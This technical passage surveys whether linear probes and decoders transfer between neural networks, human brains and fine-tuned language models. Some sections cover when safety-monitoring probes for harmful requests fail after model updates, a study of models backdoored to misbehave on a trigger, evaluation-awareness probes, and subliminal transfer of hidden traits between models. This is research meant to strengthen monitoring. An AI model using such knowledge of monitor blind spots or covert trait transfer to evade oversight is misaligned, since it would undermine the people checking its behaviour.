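Training adjusts the query inputs, the encoders and the final predictor together. Suppose two units respond to three query inputs with (0.8, 0.1, 0.4) and (−0.3, 0.5, 0.2). Swapping the units doesn't change the set of lists, so the prediction stays the same. Flipping the sign of the first unit does change the set, because that unit's list becomes (−0.8, −0.1, −0.4). The encoder therefore has to learn from examples that a list and its negative can mean the same thing.

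### When the responses determine the network

Sarangi and colleagues prove that a network's activations on a limited number of query inputs can determine all its weights. The theorem covers fully connected networks whose activation function σ is analytic (given by a power series around every point), injective (never producing the same output from two different inputs) and not a polynomial, such as tanh. The number of query inputs, N, must be larger than the width of the widest layer, including the input and output layers. Then, for almost every choice of query inputs and almost all pairs of weight settings θ and θ′, if the two networks have equal activations in every layer for all the query inputs, θ = θ′.

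The proof recovers the weights one layer at a time. If xᵢ is the vector of activations in layer i, undoing the nonlinearity gives

σ⁻¹(xᵢ) = Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ,

which is a set of linear equations for the weights Wᵢ and biases bᵢ. A unit that reads from 32 others has 33 unknowns, so 33 query inputs are enough. With too few, some changes to the weights are invisible. As Heo, Seo and Yoo (2026) point out in *What Linear Probes Miss*, adding a matrix Z to the weights changes no response if Z sends every query vector to zero.

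Ignoring the order of the units loses no information about the function a network computes. If two networks produce the same unordered sets, one can reorder the units of the first so that its activations match those of the second. By the theorem, the reordered network has the same weights as the second, so both compute the same function.

The theorem excludes the sine networks in the image benchmarks because sine is not injective. Since sin(π − z) = sin(z), negating a unit's incoming weights and replacing its bias b with π − b leaves every activation unchanged, so activations can't distinguish the two settings. Another theorem in the same paper covers sine networks using only their final outputs. It identifies the function, not the weights, and requires 2q + 1 query inputs for a network with q weights. The MNIST fits would need 2,371 inputs, about three times the number of pixels in the image.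 For ReLU networks, no finite number is enough, because two networks can differ only in a narrow bump that falls between the query inputs.

Even if a network can be recovered from its responses, a reader will work on new fits only if different fits of similar signals respond in similar ways. The theorem does not cover this condition.

### What the hidden layers add

ProbeGen reads only the final outputs for the query inputs, so relabelling the hidden units cannot affect it. For an image fit, those outputs are the colours at the chosen points, so ProbeGen is close to an ordinary classifier given a sample of the picture. This makes its 98.4 percent on MNIST less surprising. HiddenProbe also reads the hidden layers, but improves the scores by only 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points. Such small gains are weak evidence that the hidden layers contain anything useful beyond the picture itself. The gain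 is larger on CIFAR-10 with altered copies of the images, from 56.3 to 60.6 percent.

Hidden layers might help more when the label concerns the network's behaviour. Sarangi and colleagues also predicted how accurate image classifiers would be on test data, and scored the predictions by how well they ranked the classifiers (Kendall's τ, where 1 is a perfect ranking). Adding hidden layers improved the score by about 0.01 on four of five collections, and from 0.873 to 0.957 on the fifth, whose classifiers read photographed house numbers. HiddenProbe did about as well as ProbeGen or better with half as many query inputs, but that comparison used a single random seed.

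### Networks that solve physical equations

Some networks are fits to one physical system and still contain quantities that vary from input to input, so per-instance probes are possible. A physics-informed neural network takes a position x and a time t and returns the solution u of an equation. One example is the Burgers equation, a simple model of how shock waves form:

uₜ + u·uₓ = ν·uₓₓ.

The subscripts denote rates of change in time and space, and ν sets the strength of diffusion. Training penalises any difference between the two sides of the equation, as well as errors at the start time and the boundaries. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) trained 36 such networks, using three seeds for each of 12 equations. Each network had five layers of 128 tanh units.

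The researchers tested whether a network encodes the separate terms of its equation, such as the diffusion term ν·uₓₓ. For each network, they recorded the activations at 20,000 points in space and time, fitted a linear probe on 80 percent of the points and scored it on the rest. The terms' true values came from exact or independently computed solutions. Using the network's own output would have been circular, because the output is a linear function of the last hidden layer.

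Probes on untrained networks can also have a high R², so Patil and colleagues fitted the same probes to control networks, some untrained and some trained on other equations. They counted a term as learned only if its R² exceeded the 95th percentile of the controls. For the heat equation, whose solution is a smooth bump that spreads out, probes on every network, including the controls, had an R² close to 1. The test therefore could not show that training had added anything, even though the trained networks' solutions were within 0.1 percent of the correct one.

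Equations with sharper features gave clearer results. Patil and colleagues recorded five predictions before training networks on three new equations, and all five held. For the probe scores, they required a margin of 0.05 over the controls. The table shows R² for probes of the last hidden layer and for a simpler predictor that uses only x, t and the network's output.

| Equation | Term | Trained networks | Controls, 95th percentile | From x, t and output |
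|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, new starting conditions | Advection | 0.993 | 0.558 | 0.84 |
| Burgers, new starting conditions | Diffusion | 0.991 | 0.149 | 0.36 |
| Modified Burgers | Advection | 0.996 | 0.819 | 0.81 |
| Modified Burgers | Diffusion | 0.988 | 0.616 | 0.58 |
| Advection–diffusion | Advection | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.96 |
| Advection–diffusion | Diffusion | 0.998 | 0.224 | 0.70 |

The diffusion terms are better evidence than the advection terms (u·uₓ in the Burgers equation), because one can largely compute the advection terms from the output. The comparison with the output is only rough, since the prediction from the output used 20 features and the probe used 128.

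The controls rule out the possibility that any network of this shape would encode the terms, but they don't include networks trained to fit the same solution without using the equation, as a neural field would be. Such a network might also need units that respond near a shock, and a linear probe could combine those units into the diffusion term. Patil and colleagues have shown that training on a particular problem lets a linear probe recover the terms, but not that this depends on the equation rather than just its solution.

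Networks that failed to solve their equation mostly lacked this structure. In one case with a sharp shock, a probe for the steepness of the solution had an R² of 0.537, below the controls' 0.815. In another, a learned direction had a correlation of 0.96 with x − 30t, but the correlation vanished once Patil and colleagues accounted for time, t, which almost entirely determines x − 30t over the range tested.

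Patil and colleagues fitted each probe within a single network, so we don't know whether three networks trained on one equation encode its diffusion term along the same direction. The symmetries of tanh units give no reason to expect that they do. A pooled probe could answer this only if it were tested on a network left out of the fit. Each network's activations vary mostly along roughly three to five of the 128 dimensions, so one probe could easily fit three unrelated directions.

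## One encoder per person: decoders pooled across brain recordings

Brain recordings raise the same problem, with people in place of trained networks. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, a sign of neural activity, in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. A decoder is a probe that uses these measurements to predict, for example, what picture a person is looking at. To pool recordings from several people, an experimenter stacks them in one table with a column for each voxel, so column 7 has to mean the same thing in every brain.

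Software can warp each brain onto a standard template, which lines up coarse features such as the regions that respond more to faces than to houses, but finer patterns still don't match. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperalignment*, argue that people share the information in these patterns but that each brain lays it out differently on the cortex. The distances between the patterns for different stimuli are much the same from brain to brain, so a rotation can help align one brain's patterns with another's.

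Each model fitted to a person's recordings adds its own coordinate system. *Comparing high-dimensional neural recordings by aligning their low-dimensional latent representations* (Dabagia, Kording and Dyer, 2022) illustrates this by reducing the activity of five simulated neurons to two principal components. Raising one neuron's baseline firing rate, or replacing another neuron with noise, rotates the two-dimensional picture but leaves its structure unchanged.

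### Hyperalignment

Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011) introduced the standard remedy, hyperalignment, in *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space*. They scanned 21 people watching *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and used 1,000 voxels from each person's ventral temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. Using the moments of the film as anchor inputs, they applied Procrustes to rotate each person's voxel axes towards the group average. They then classified one person's responses using only other people's data. The table gives the percentage correct.

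| Task | Chance | Other people's data, anatomical alignment | Other people's data, hyperalignment | Person's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify an 18-second film segment | below 1 | 32.0 | 70.6 | not possible |
| Seven kinds of faces and objects | 14.3 | 44.6 | 63.9 | 63.2 |
| Six animal species | 16.7 | 37.4 | 68.0 | 68.9 |

With anatomical alignment alone, scores are well above chance, so brains are more like the toy networks whose directions partly agree than the ones whose directions are orthogonal. After hyperalignment, a classifier trained on other people's data does as well as one trained on the person's own. That doesn't quite show that the brains match, because a classifier trained on nine or ten other people also has more examples to learn from.

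Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of anchors. When Haxby and colleagues aligned people using still pictures of faces and objects, accuracy on film segments was 17.6 percent, compared with 65.8 percent for the same people after alignment on the film. When they used pictures of animals, it was 28.3 percent, compared with 74.9 percent after alignment on the film. But the anchors did not have to include the test categories. Accuracy for faces, objects and animals did not change when every scene with a monkey, dog, insect or bird was removed from the film used for alignment.

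### Decoders trained on several people

*Aligning Brain Functions Boosts the Decoding of Visual Semantics in Novel Subjects* (Thual, Benchetrit and colleagues, 2023) tested pooling directly. Three people watched the same videos in a scanner. For each video frame, a linear decoder predicted the activations of CLIP, a network trained on images and text. The researchers ranked the true activations for 500 frames by their similarity to the prediction and recorded the correct frame's rank as a percentage, where 0 is perfect and 50 is chance.

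A decoder trained on all three people's stacked recordings did well on each person even when the brains were aligned only by anatomy. Functional alignment, which matches brains by their responses, improved the decoder slightly, to about the level of separate decoders for each person. As in the toy example, the good score without functional alignment is weak evidence of shared patterns, because the recordings had 20,484 columns and came from only three people.

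The problem appeared when decoders were tested on new people. Thual and colleagues repeated the experiment on four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. They trained a decoder on one person and tested it on another, for all 12 ordered pairs. The median ranks for the most detailed CLIP activations, averaged over people or pairs, were as follows.

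| Test data | Median rank, percent |
|---|---|
| Same person as in training | 4.6 |
| New person, anatomical alignment | 27.2 |
| New person, functional alignment | 11.5 |

Functional alignment helped in all 12 pairs. It also helped with three other sets of image features, except in two pairs with one set of low-level features. In the video data, a decoder trained on two aligned people did better on the third person than one trained on a single person.

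Their alignment method is not a rotation. It uses optimal transport, which here amounts to a soft reordering of the measurement points on the cortex. A table P holds non-negative weights, where Pᵢⱼ is the share of point i in the new brain that goes to point j in the reference brain. The method looks for the P that minimises

(1 − α) Σ ‖xᵢ − x′ⱼ‖² Pᵢⱼ + α Σ (dᵢₖ − d′ⱼₗ)² Pᵢⱼ Pₖₗ,

plus two terms that keep the weights spread out. The first sum is small if matched points respond alike to the same video, where xᵢ and x′ⱼ are their responses over time. The second is small if points that are close together on one cortex go to points that are close together on the other, where d and d′ are distances along the cortex. The aligned activity at each reference point is then a weighted average of the new person's activity. Non-negative weights cannot reverse a sign, which a rotation or reflection can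 do, but the method makes use of anatomy, which a plain rotation ignores.

Thirty minutes of shared video were enough to align a new person. The borrowed decoder then did about as well as one trained on roughly 100 minutes of that person's own data. When the new person had plenty of data, a decoder trained on it was usually better. The method requires everyone to watch the same videos, which rules out most existing collections of recordings.

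### Finding a map without shared pictures

Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, removed that requirement. They used all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, each of whom saw thousands of photographs that nobody else saw, up to three times each. For each person they trained a separate encoder, which turns a recording into 128 numbers and learns to give the same numbers whenever that person sees the same photograph.

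To align two people, the method groups each person's encoded responses into clusters, then matches the clusters by the distances between them. Suppose one person's responses form clusters for food, animals and vehicles. The distances are 5 between food and animals, 4 between animals and vehicles, and 3 between food and vehicles. The other person's clusters have no labels, but clusters 1 and 3 are 5 apart, clusters 1 and 2 are 4 apart, and clusters 2 and 3 are 3 apart. All the distances agree only if cluster 1 is animals, cluster 2 is vehicles and cluster 3 is food. This matching doesn't require the two people to have seen any of the same pictures.

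The matched clusters then act as rough anchors. For each response in one person, the method finds responses in the other that have similar relations to the anchors, averages them, and treats the average as the missing partner. Procrustes fits a rotation to these pairs. The method applies the rotation, finds better pairs by looking for nearest neighbours, fits again, and repeats.

Marcos-Manchón and colleagues tested the maps on 515 held-out photographs that all eight people had seen. For each photograph, they checked whether the nearest response in the other person came from the same photograph. The rotation found the right photograph 78 percent of the time. Rotations fitted to real pairs, up to 485 for any two people, succeeded 88 percent of the time. Comparing the recordings' principal components directly, without encoders or alignment, succeeded 0.7 percent of the time.

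With real pairs, a regularised linear map that was free to stretch the space did about as well as a rotation (88.6 against 88.2 percent). That fits the idea that the encoded spaces differ mainly by a rotation, though the researchers have not directly tested whether distances are preserved. They note that the encoders' shared architecture and training objective may account for some of the agreement.

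The method should fail when the geometry is too regular, as with the evenly spaced colours that Xu and Kanan studied. It also requires both people's pictures to come from the same mixture. If one person had seen mostly animals and the other mostly vehicles, the nearest-neighbour search would pair animals with vehicles. The Natural Scenes Dataset meets this condition by design, because everyone's photographs come from the same collection.

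The search can end in a poor map even when a correct one exists, depending on the random start of the clustering. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues therefore computed ten candidate maps for each ordered pair of people and kept the most consistent set, meaning that going from person 1 to person 2 to person 3 gave nearly the same result as going straight from 1 to 3. Combining the chosen maps into one shared space raised accuracy from 78 to 82 percent.

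This check catches isolated errors but not consistent ones. Suppose the map from person 1 to person 2 is right, but the maps from each of them to person 3 reverse the sign of some quantity. The direct route from 1 to 3 and the route through 2 then both reverse the sign once, so they agree. Detecting the mistake would require a paired input or some other outside information.

### Reading one person's brain with another's decoder

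Retrieval shows that individual responses correspond, but not that a decoder built for one person can use another person's responses. Jassim, Bosch and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI*, tested this on the four people who completed all the scanning sessions. Their encoders divide the cortex into 500 parcels and give each a vector of 512 numbers, a much richer description than 128 numbers.

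The encoders never received the photographs or anything computed from them. In training, an encoder received one recording of the brain's response to a photograph, with some parcels hidden. A second network then used the encoder's output to predict the encoded version of another recording, made when the same person saw the same photograph again. Representing whatever the photograph evokes each time helps this prediction, while representing scanner noise or the person's state does not, because those differ between the two occasions.

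Jassim and colleagues then froze the encoders and trained two decoding heads for each person, one that writes a caption for the photograph and one that rebuilds the image. The heads did use captions and images in training. With these heads, the frozen encoders performed nearly as well as systems that used captions and images throughout training. Their captions scored 0.674 on CIDEr, compared with 0.679 for the fully supervised system. CIDEr measures how many distinctive phrases a caption shares with captions written by people.

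To align two people, they used the method of Marcos-Manchón and colleagues with a separate rotation for each parcel. They fitted the rotations on the 9,000 photographs that only one of the two people had seen, and tested on the 1,000 that everyone had seen. They then applied a head trained on one person to another's aligned activations without retraining it. The table shows averages over the four people or the 12 ordered pairs, for heads that use only the 66 parcels in visual areas.

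| Measure | Same person | Other person, unaligned | Other person, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption score (CIDEr) | 0.674 | 0.000 | 0.453 |
| Rebuilt image resembles the right photograph more than another, by CLIP (chance 50 percent) | 93.0 | 52.1 | 84.0 |
| Right photograph found among 300 (chance 0.3 percent) | 97.2 | 0.6 | 62.4 |

Without alignment, the heads failed completely, even though the encoders shared an architecture, a training method and a map of the cortex. Their captions scored below the 0.061 reached by a control in which the head received responses to the wrong photographs. In that control, the activations still came from the right person, so the head at least wrote a plausible caption for some photograph. After alignment, captions recovered about two thirds of the same-person score.

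The alignment used no paired stimuli, but it did rely on anatomy. It maps each parcel to the parcel at the same place in the other brain, so anatomy gives the coarse correspondence and the alignment only has to find the fine one. The complete map also allows some stretching, so it is not a pure rotation. Before rotating, Jassim and colleagues whitened each person's activations, which gives them equal variance in every direction, and afterwards they restored the other person's variances. These two steps raised the share of photographs matched correctly between people, out of 1,000, from 49 to 59 percent.

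Alignment also depended on good encoders. The same method matched almost no photographs when applied to the recordings themselves, with their dimensions reduced. It did no better with encoders trained to predict hidden parcels within a single recording, and these encoders also did badly at matching two recordings from the same person. A failed alignment is therefore weak evidence that two brains represent pictures differently if the encodings are poor.

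### When subjects behave differently

Bishop, Hesselink and colleagues (2026), in *Deep probabilistic model synthesis enables unified modeling of whole-brain neural activity*, examined a case where the subjects' experiences don't match. They used recordings of about 80,000 neurons per larval zebrafish, made while the fish followed moving stripes. The researchers took only forward swimming from one fish, only left turns from a second and only right turns from a third. For each fish they fitted a model that summarises the activity in ten dimensions, then tried to bring the three models into one space by matching the distributions of their activity.

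Matching the distributions of activity from fish that each performed one behaviour failed to reproduce the arrangement of the three behaviours that appears when a single fish performs all of them. In each fish, the strongest pattern of activity reflects the one behaviour it performed, so the best match between two distributions aligns a left turn with a right turn. More generally, Dabagia and colleagues state that matching distributions is ill-posed when the recordings have too little structure in common.

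Bishop and colleagues instead used the positions of the neurons to get the right arrangement. Their method learns how a neuron's weights in the model depend on its position in the brain, and lets the weights for each fish deviate from this rule as far as that fish's data require. Data from some fish could then make up for behaviours missing from others. For behaviours absent from a fish's own training data, adding data from fish that had performed other behaviours gave better models than adding the same amount of data on the same behaviour, in 100 of 108 comparisons. Networks trained from different seeds have no equivalent positions that could be used to match their units.

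### Why a remaining gap may be real

Two networks that differ only in their seed learn from the same data, whereas encoders fitted to different people also describe different brains. One person may distinguish breeds of dog that look alike to another, and no rotation would remove that difference. Even with paired data, decoding after alignment is often less accurate across people than within a person. In *Towards a common template for neural reinforcement of finger individuation*, classifiers of finger movements were 46.0 percent accurate across people with anatomical alignment, 88.8 percent with hyperalignment and 94.7 percent within a person.

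Some of the gap in the caption scores probably comes from the recordings. Of the four people that Jassim and colleagues studied, participant 5 had the best captions from their own head (0.771) and the best average from other people's heads (0.53). Participant 7 had the worst of both (0.598 and 0.36), and the other two ranked between them in the same order on both scores. Noisy recordings would produce this pattern, but four people are too few to be sure. Estimating the map without pairs must also reduce performance, as it did for Marcos-Manchón and colleagues.

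A more flexible map could close more of the gap, but Dabagia and colleagues warn that a powerful enough alignment network can overfit to the target and suppress features that are really new in the other recording. A better way to interpret the gap is to train two encoders from different seeds on the same person's recordings, align them, and exchange their decoding heads. Any loss would come from the encoders and the alignment, since the brain is the same. If the loss between two people is larger, and their recordings are equally clean, the excess is evidence that their brains represent the pictures differently.

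## Fine-tuned models and checkpoints that share a start

Networks that start from the same trained weights usually keep the same coordinates, so one probe can often read several of them without first aligning their coordinates. Most such networks come from fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on new data. A developer trains a base model to predict text, then fine-tunes copies of it into chat models, reasoning models and specialised versions.

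### Why the coordinates persist

The random seed determines which of many equivalent arrangements the base model ends up with, and fine-tuning starts from that arrangement. Swapping two units would mean moving all their weights a long way without changing the output. Rotating the residual stream would require every layer that reads from or writes to it to rotate at the same time. Neither change would lower the loss, so gradual training doesn't push the weights toward either.

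Fine-tuning still moves directions. Suppose a layer encodes y along a direction u of length 1, and fine-tuning adds a component at right angles to u that is 0.7 times as long. This turns the direction for y by 35 degrees, but the old probe works as well as before because the component along u hasn't changed. If the direction instead turns by 35 degrees and keeps its length, the component along u shrinks to 82 percent of its old size. With s² = 0.1, the toy probe's R² falls from 0.91 to 0.85, compared with −0.08 on an instance with an orthogonal direction.

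Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether coordinates survive fine-tuning by building hybrids from the base and fine-tuned versions of two language models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. Each hybrid combined the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of the other version of the same model, with no map between them. All the hybrids produced fluent text, so the upper layers could still use the lower layers' output. But fine-tuning had changed the information in that output. Replacing the bottom eight layers of base Apertus with fine-tuned ones was enough to remove its modest ability to tell AI-written textbook summaries from human ones.

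### Probes carried from base models to their successors

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models. The training prompts came from XSTest, which contrasts unsafe requests with safe ones that use the same alarming words, such as asking how to "kill" a computer process. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the AUC on types of prompt left out of training. The angles measure how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned in each successor.

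| Base model | AUC on base | AUC on reasoning model | Angle | AUC on chat model | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 35° | 0.872 | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35° | 0.925 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31° | 0.926 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 31° | 0.938 | 17° |

The angle does not predict the change in AUC. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts that a newly trained probe finds, more than the 82 to 86 percent expected if rotation alone had weakened them. Part of the rotation is therefore probably at right angles to what the probe measures, like the added component in the toy example. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so the effect of fine-tuning was not specific to safety.

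Probe directions may rotate mostly early in fine-tuning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared the directions of probes for whether a model is being tested, across the published training stages of OLMo. The cosine similarity between the base model's direction and those of the fine-tuned stages was 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Among the three fine-tuned stages, it was at least 0.998.

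Tsatsos recounts an experiment that also shows the contrast with unrelated models. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. A direction that detected the trigger transferred well between models that had different hidden goals but the same base model, but not between models with different bases.

### When fine-tuning breaks a probe

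Some probes work less well even after small updates to a model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four properties on two chat models, at six layers each, and kept the probes fixed when the models were updated. The main updates were quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, and LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The share of probes that lost 0.05 or more of AUC was 1 to 3 percent after quantisation, 43 percent after LoRA, and 54 percent after LoRA was applied to a quantised model.

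Much of the apparent conflict between these results and those of Tsatsos may come from what the probes detect. Duan also trained one set of probes on XSTest, and only 8 percent of those had a large drop across all updates. Large drops were most common among probes for private information, at 57 percent, but those probes were also the weakest to begin with, and some of the fine-tuning specifically taught the models to remove private information. Duan counted every layer tested, whereas Tsatsos chose a good layer for each probe. A common start therefore doesn't protect every quantity equally, even when fine-tuning adds few weights.

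A probe can also keep ranking inputs correctly while its threshold fails. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version. The share of these prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, yet AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. If the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed, an upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations would produce this increase. If the scores of harmful prompts shifted by a similar amount, the ranking would barely change.

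Aligning the activations does not reliably correct the probe's threshold. When Shire and Kim mapped the new activations back to the old ones with a regularised linear map, the share of prompts flagged was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. With Procrustes, it was off by that much in 13. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts worked better and needed no new labels. If a probe fails on a related model, an experimenter should therefore check whether it still ranks prompts correctly before concluding that its direction is wrong.

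### A probe rebuilt from ten activations

When the ranking fails too, the cause may be a simple transformation of the activation space or a change in how the model represents the quantity. Leask and Al Moubayed address this by rewriting a probe's direction as a weighted sum of activations. As few as ten activations are enough to maintain the probe's performance on the task. Since each activation comes from a known input, one can run the same inputs through another model and sum its activations with the same weights.

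1. Fit a linear probe to the base model and take its direction w.
2. Find a few inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights α₁, α₂, … for which w ≈ Σ αᵢ h(xᵢ), where h(xᵢ) is the base model's activation for input xᵢ.
3. Run the same inputs through the fine-tuned model and record its activations h′(xᵢ) at the same layer.
4. Add these up with the old weights to get the new direction, w′ = Σ αᵢ h′(xᵢ).
5. Score w′ on the fine-tuned model and compare it with the unchanged w.

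Matching pursuit is one way to do the second step. It picks the stored activation that best matches the target, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on the remainder. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) uses it to write an activation as a sum of others, each labelled with the prompt and token it came from.

To see which changes of coordinates the rebuilt probe survives, suppose that h′ = Mh + c for every input, and measure activations from their mean in each model so that c drops out. The new direction is then w′ = Mw, and an input's score is

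w′ · h′ = w · (MᵀM h).

If M is a rotation or reflection, MᵀM is the identity and every score stays the same. Uniform scaling multiplies every score by the same positive number, which preserves their order.

A general affine map also stretches some directions more than others, so the plain sum can fail. Suppose two independent units have activations h₁ and h₂, each with variance 1, and the probe w = (1, 0) reads h₁. If the fine-tuned model's activations are (h₁ + h₂, h₂), the rebuilt direction is still (1, 0), but its output is h₁ + h₂, which predicts h₁ with an R² of 0.

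Correcting for the covariance solves this. Let C and C′ be the covariance matrices of the two models' activations. In the second step, one writes Cw instead of w as the weighted sum, and in the fourth step one multiplies the rebuilt sum by the inverse of C′:

w′ = C′⁻¹ Σ αᵢ h′(xᵢ).

Because C′ = MCMᵀ, every score now stays the same for any invertible M. In the example, w′ becomes (1, −1) and gives (h₁ + h₂) − h₂ = h₁. Leask and Al Moubayed state that their probes are invariant to affine transformations. A plain sum is invariant only to rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and shifts, so full invariance requires a correction like this one.

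According to their abstract, poor transfer from base to fine-tuned models is in some cases "partially due to simple transformations", but the abstract gives no percentage. Duan tested a related repair, a map fitted without labels to paired activations from the original and updated models. It recovered about 92 to 102 percent of the lost AUC for private information and 99 to 111 percent for harmfulness. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs made the probes much worse. For these updates, then, a change of coordinates explains nearly all of the loss. Duan's map can use many more inputs than a sum of ten activations, so the sum may recover less.

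### Checkpoints of one training run

Checkpoints from a single training run also share a start, but their coordinates can drift far apart. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 3 of one Pythia-70m run at step 3,000, where its explained variance was 0.907. The same autoencoder had an explained variance of −0.86 on that layer at step 143,000, and a Procrustes rotation raised it to 0.73. McCann acknowledges that this result rests on one run and one layer. Without a test on shuffled pairs, we also can't tell how much of the recovery came from matching the covariance.

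The fitted rotation was at a distance of 16.81 from no rotation, about half the 32 expected between seeds. That distance implies a trace of 371, so the average cosine between a direction and its rotated version is 371/512, or 0.72. In the toy example, a probe for one quantity would still have an R² of 0.80 at that angle. Transferring an autoencoder is harder because it has to reproduce the activations along every direction, and changes in their mean or scale add to its error.

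Step 3,000 is also very early. Van der Wal and colleagues found that probe scores on Pythia were still rising steeply at that point, so the model was still forming its representation. Later checkpoints seem more stable. In McCann's small bracket-tracking transformer, autoencoders carried without rotation from step 30,000 to step 58,000 had an explained variance of 0.90 to 0.95. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) fitted a probe of task success at step 400,000 of Apertus-8B that still had an AUC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000.

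### Traits that pass between relatives

Experiments without probes also suggest that a common start matters. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and fine-tuned a "student" model on number sequences the teacher wrote. When both were copies of GPT-4.1 nano, fine-tuning raised how often the student named owls as its favourite animal from 12 percent to over 60 percent. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. One exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same weights.

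A short calculation shows why the start matters. Suppose teacher and student both begin at weights θ, and the teacher's training has moved it a small distance to θ + Δ. Its outputs on any input then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes a small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap of this step with the teacher's change is

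Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights or, at worst, sideways. A student that starts elsewhere has different derivatives, so its step has no particular relation to Δ.

Even a shared random start is enough, as with the neural fields. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher on handwritten digits, then used images of pure noise to train a student to imitate some of the teacher's extra outputs, which had no role in classifying digits. The student then classified over half of real digits correctly, but only if it had started from the same initial weights as the teacher. These experiments concern changes to weights and do not measure probe directions, but they support the same explanation, that a change learned in one network has a matching effect in another only while their weights play corresponding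 roles.

### What a pooled probe shows when it works only on relatives

Suppose someone fine-tunes ten toy models from one base, and fine-tuning rotates the direction for y by 35 degrees in a different way in each model, without changing its length. Any two of the ten directions then have a cosine of 0.67. With s² = 0.1, a probe fitted to pooled data from the ten models has an R² of 0.86 on an eleventh model from the same base. On a model from another seed, whose direction is orthogonal to all of these, its R² is −0.11.

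The held-out score of 0.86 supports the claim that fine-tuning preserves the quantity along nearly the same direction, and the probe will probably work on other models fine-tuned in similar ways. But all eleven models inherited their coordinates from one training run, so they provide only one observation of where that kind of training puts the direction, and more fine-tuned versions from the same run would not add another.

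To claim that separately trained models share a direction, the researcher has to leave out whole families, so that no model used to fit the probe shares a base with the test model. Testing whether the outside model encodes the quantity requires a probe trained on that model, so the −0.11 does not show that the quantity is absent.

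## Carrying probes between different language models

Language models from different developers usually differ in width, depth, tokeniser and training data as well as seed. If one has 2,560 activations per layer and another has 4,096, a shared probe needs a map between the two activation spaces. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, fitted such maps between six models from four families (two Qwen models, two Gemma models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B). They transferred probes from every model to every other, for a total of 30 ordered pairs.

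Their anchors were 600 unlabelled sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, chosen without regard to what the probes detect. All activations came from the last token of each prompt, at the layer 60 percent of the way through each model.

### A rotation between unequal widths

Orthogonal Procrustes still works when the widths differ. The cross-product matrix becomes rectangular, and its singular value decomposition pairs directions in the source model with directions in the target. The map R sends each paired source direction to its match in the target and maps unpaired directions to zero. Since 600 centred points span at most 599 dimensions, R pairs at most 599 directions, and it preserves lengths and angles only within the span of the paired source directions.

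Suppose the source has two units and the target has three. For two anchors, the source's centred activations are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the target's are (1.2, 1.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Two more anchors have the negatives of these activations. R then maps (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 0, 1). A source probe w = (1, 0) becomes Rw = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which returns 2 for the first anchor and 0 for the second, as w did in the source. No source direction maps to the target direction (0.8, −0.6, 0), so no carried probe can read it.

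Mapping a target activation h back to the source and scoring it there gives w · (Rᵀh), which equals (Rw) · h. One can compute Rw once and discard the map, so the carried probe takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

Probes and steering vectors transfer by the same rule if the map between models is a rotation, but by different rules if it stretches the space. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* explains that a steering vector transfers through the map from source to target, whereas a probe transfers through the transpose of the map from target to source. If the target's activations are twice as large along some axis, a steering vector's component along that axis has to double, but a probe's weight has to halve.

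### Transfer beside the target's own probe

The table shows the median AUC of carried probes over the 30 pairs and of the target models' own probes over the six models. A difference-of-means probe points from the average activation of one class to that of the other. The tuned probes are logistic regressions whose regularisation Alpman and Altun chose by cross-validation on the source model.

| Task | Carried, difference of means | Carried, tuned | Target's own, difference of means |
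|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless request (hh-rlhf) | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.982 |
| Unsafe or safe request with alarming words (XSTest) | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.980 |
| True or false answer (TruthfulQA) | 0.805 | 0.799 | 0.865 |
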